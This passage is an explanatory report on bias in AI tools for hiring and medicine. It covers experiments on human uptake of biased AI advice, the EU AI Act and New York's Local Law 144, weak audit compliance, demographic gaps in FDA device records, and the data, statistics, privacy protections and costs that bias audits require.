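In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with different messages about the AI. The table gives the error rates on samples where the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | none | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
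| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | none | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | none | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, it did almost nothing while the AI was on, but after the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never used it. A warning seems worth giving because it takes little effort, but it didn't restore the accuracy people had without the AI. It can also mislead people; Vicente and Matute cite work in which a bias warning made them trust a fair model less.

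### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on both human oversight and required checks for bias. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them. Article 14 requires them to design systems so that a person can understand the output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

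Neither duty applies yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a new regulation gave stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, but left the duties on data and oversight unchanged. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. Meanwhile, European employers must still obey discrimination law and data protection law's limits on fully automated decisions.

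No US federal law requires employers to audit hiring tools for bias, and federal policy is moving away from the statistics these audits use. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the Justice Department went further in 2026 with an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can comply, though the employer might still face a discrimination claim.

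### Compliance in New York

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters make the decisions can conclude that it needs no audit. Given the experiments on biased advice, this is a weak reason for an exemption, because a recruiter who is free to disagree with the tool may still follow it.

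The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency also relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants are poorly placed to complain because they may not know that a tool scored them and cannot see how it scored anyone else.

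### Rules for research

Funders have put stricter limits on AI in peer review than many conferences have. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The National Science Foundation bars reviewers from uploading proposals to tools it hasn't approved. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI. These rules mainly protect confidentiality, and they don't require anyone to test whether a permitted tool favours authors from famous universities.

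Other rules concern who is in a dataset. The same committee asks authors to explain how they determined participants' race or ethnicity and why it matters to the study. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, covers participants' characteristics and any steps the researchers took to make a model fair.

Public records on AI medical devices usually lack demographic data. van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities*, cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration up to 2023. Fewer than 20% of the devices had a reported age distribution, 3.6% (about 25 devices) had figures on race or ethnicity, and 1% had socio-economic details. Some makers may have collected this information without publishing it, but hospitals can't use unpublished figures when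 choosing a device.

A newer count, by Windecker and colleagues in 2025, covered 903 devices. Of the 505 with a reported clinical study, 29% had results by sex and 23% had results by age group. These figures cover results for each group, not just who took part, so we can't use them to tell whether reporting on race has improved.

### What an audit needs to find bias

The access an auditor needs depends on the test. Anyone with an account can run a paired audit of a chatbot, but calculating impact ratios requires data on real decisions, and calculating missed diagnoses also requires data on outcomes. Where people review a tool's advice, the auditor should also have their final decisions, because Gaudeul's experiment suggests that these can be biased even when the tool is fair.

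Audits also need records of which group each person belongs to. Most of the pymetrics applicants did not state their race, and an audit can't detect bias against a group that is missing from the data. Auditors should compare results for each job separately, since pooling jobs can hide bias, but Local Law 144 does not require a separate ratio for each job.

Auditors of language models also need to ask each question repeatedly, but van Kessel and colleagues report that medical evaluations tend to generate only one answer to each. Suppose a model recommends an interview 60% of the time under one name and 50% under another. A single pair of answers would favour the first name 30% of the time, favour the second 20% of the time, and show no difference the other 50%. The expected gap gives a z-score of only 1.4 with 100 answers for each name, but 3.2 with 500, which chance would rarely produce.

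A yearly audit can also go out of date when a company updates its model. van Kessel and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring after release and to set the acceptable variation between groups in advance. Otherwise a company can look at the gap first and then decide it is small enough.

### Privacy and cost

Testing for racial bias usually means recording people's race, but van Kessel and colleagues note that communities harmed by medical institutions may exercise a right not to be included in datasets. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. In hiring, an independent auditor could hold the group data so that recruiters never see it. This would protect applicants from misuse by the employer, but the auditor still couldn't test for bias if too few applicants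 agreed to provide the data.

Cost is the other common objection. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that overall compliance, including bias testing, costs €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed the problem. At the higher estimate, compliance adds about 40 cents per application for a tool that screens 100,000 applications, but €202 per application for one that screens 200. Small employers could share the cost by using a vendor's audit, but its results would reflect other customers' applicants as much as their own.
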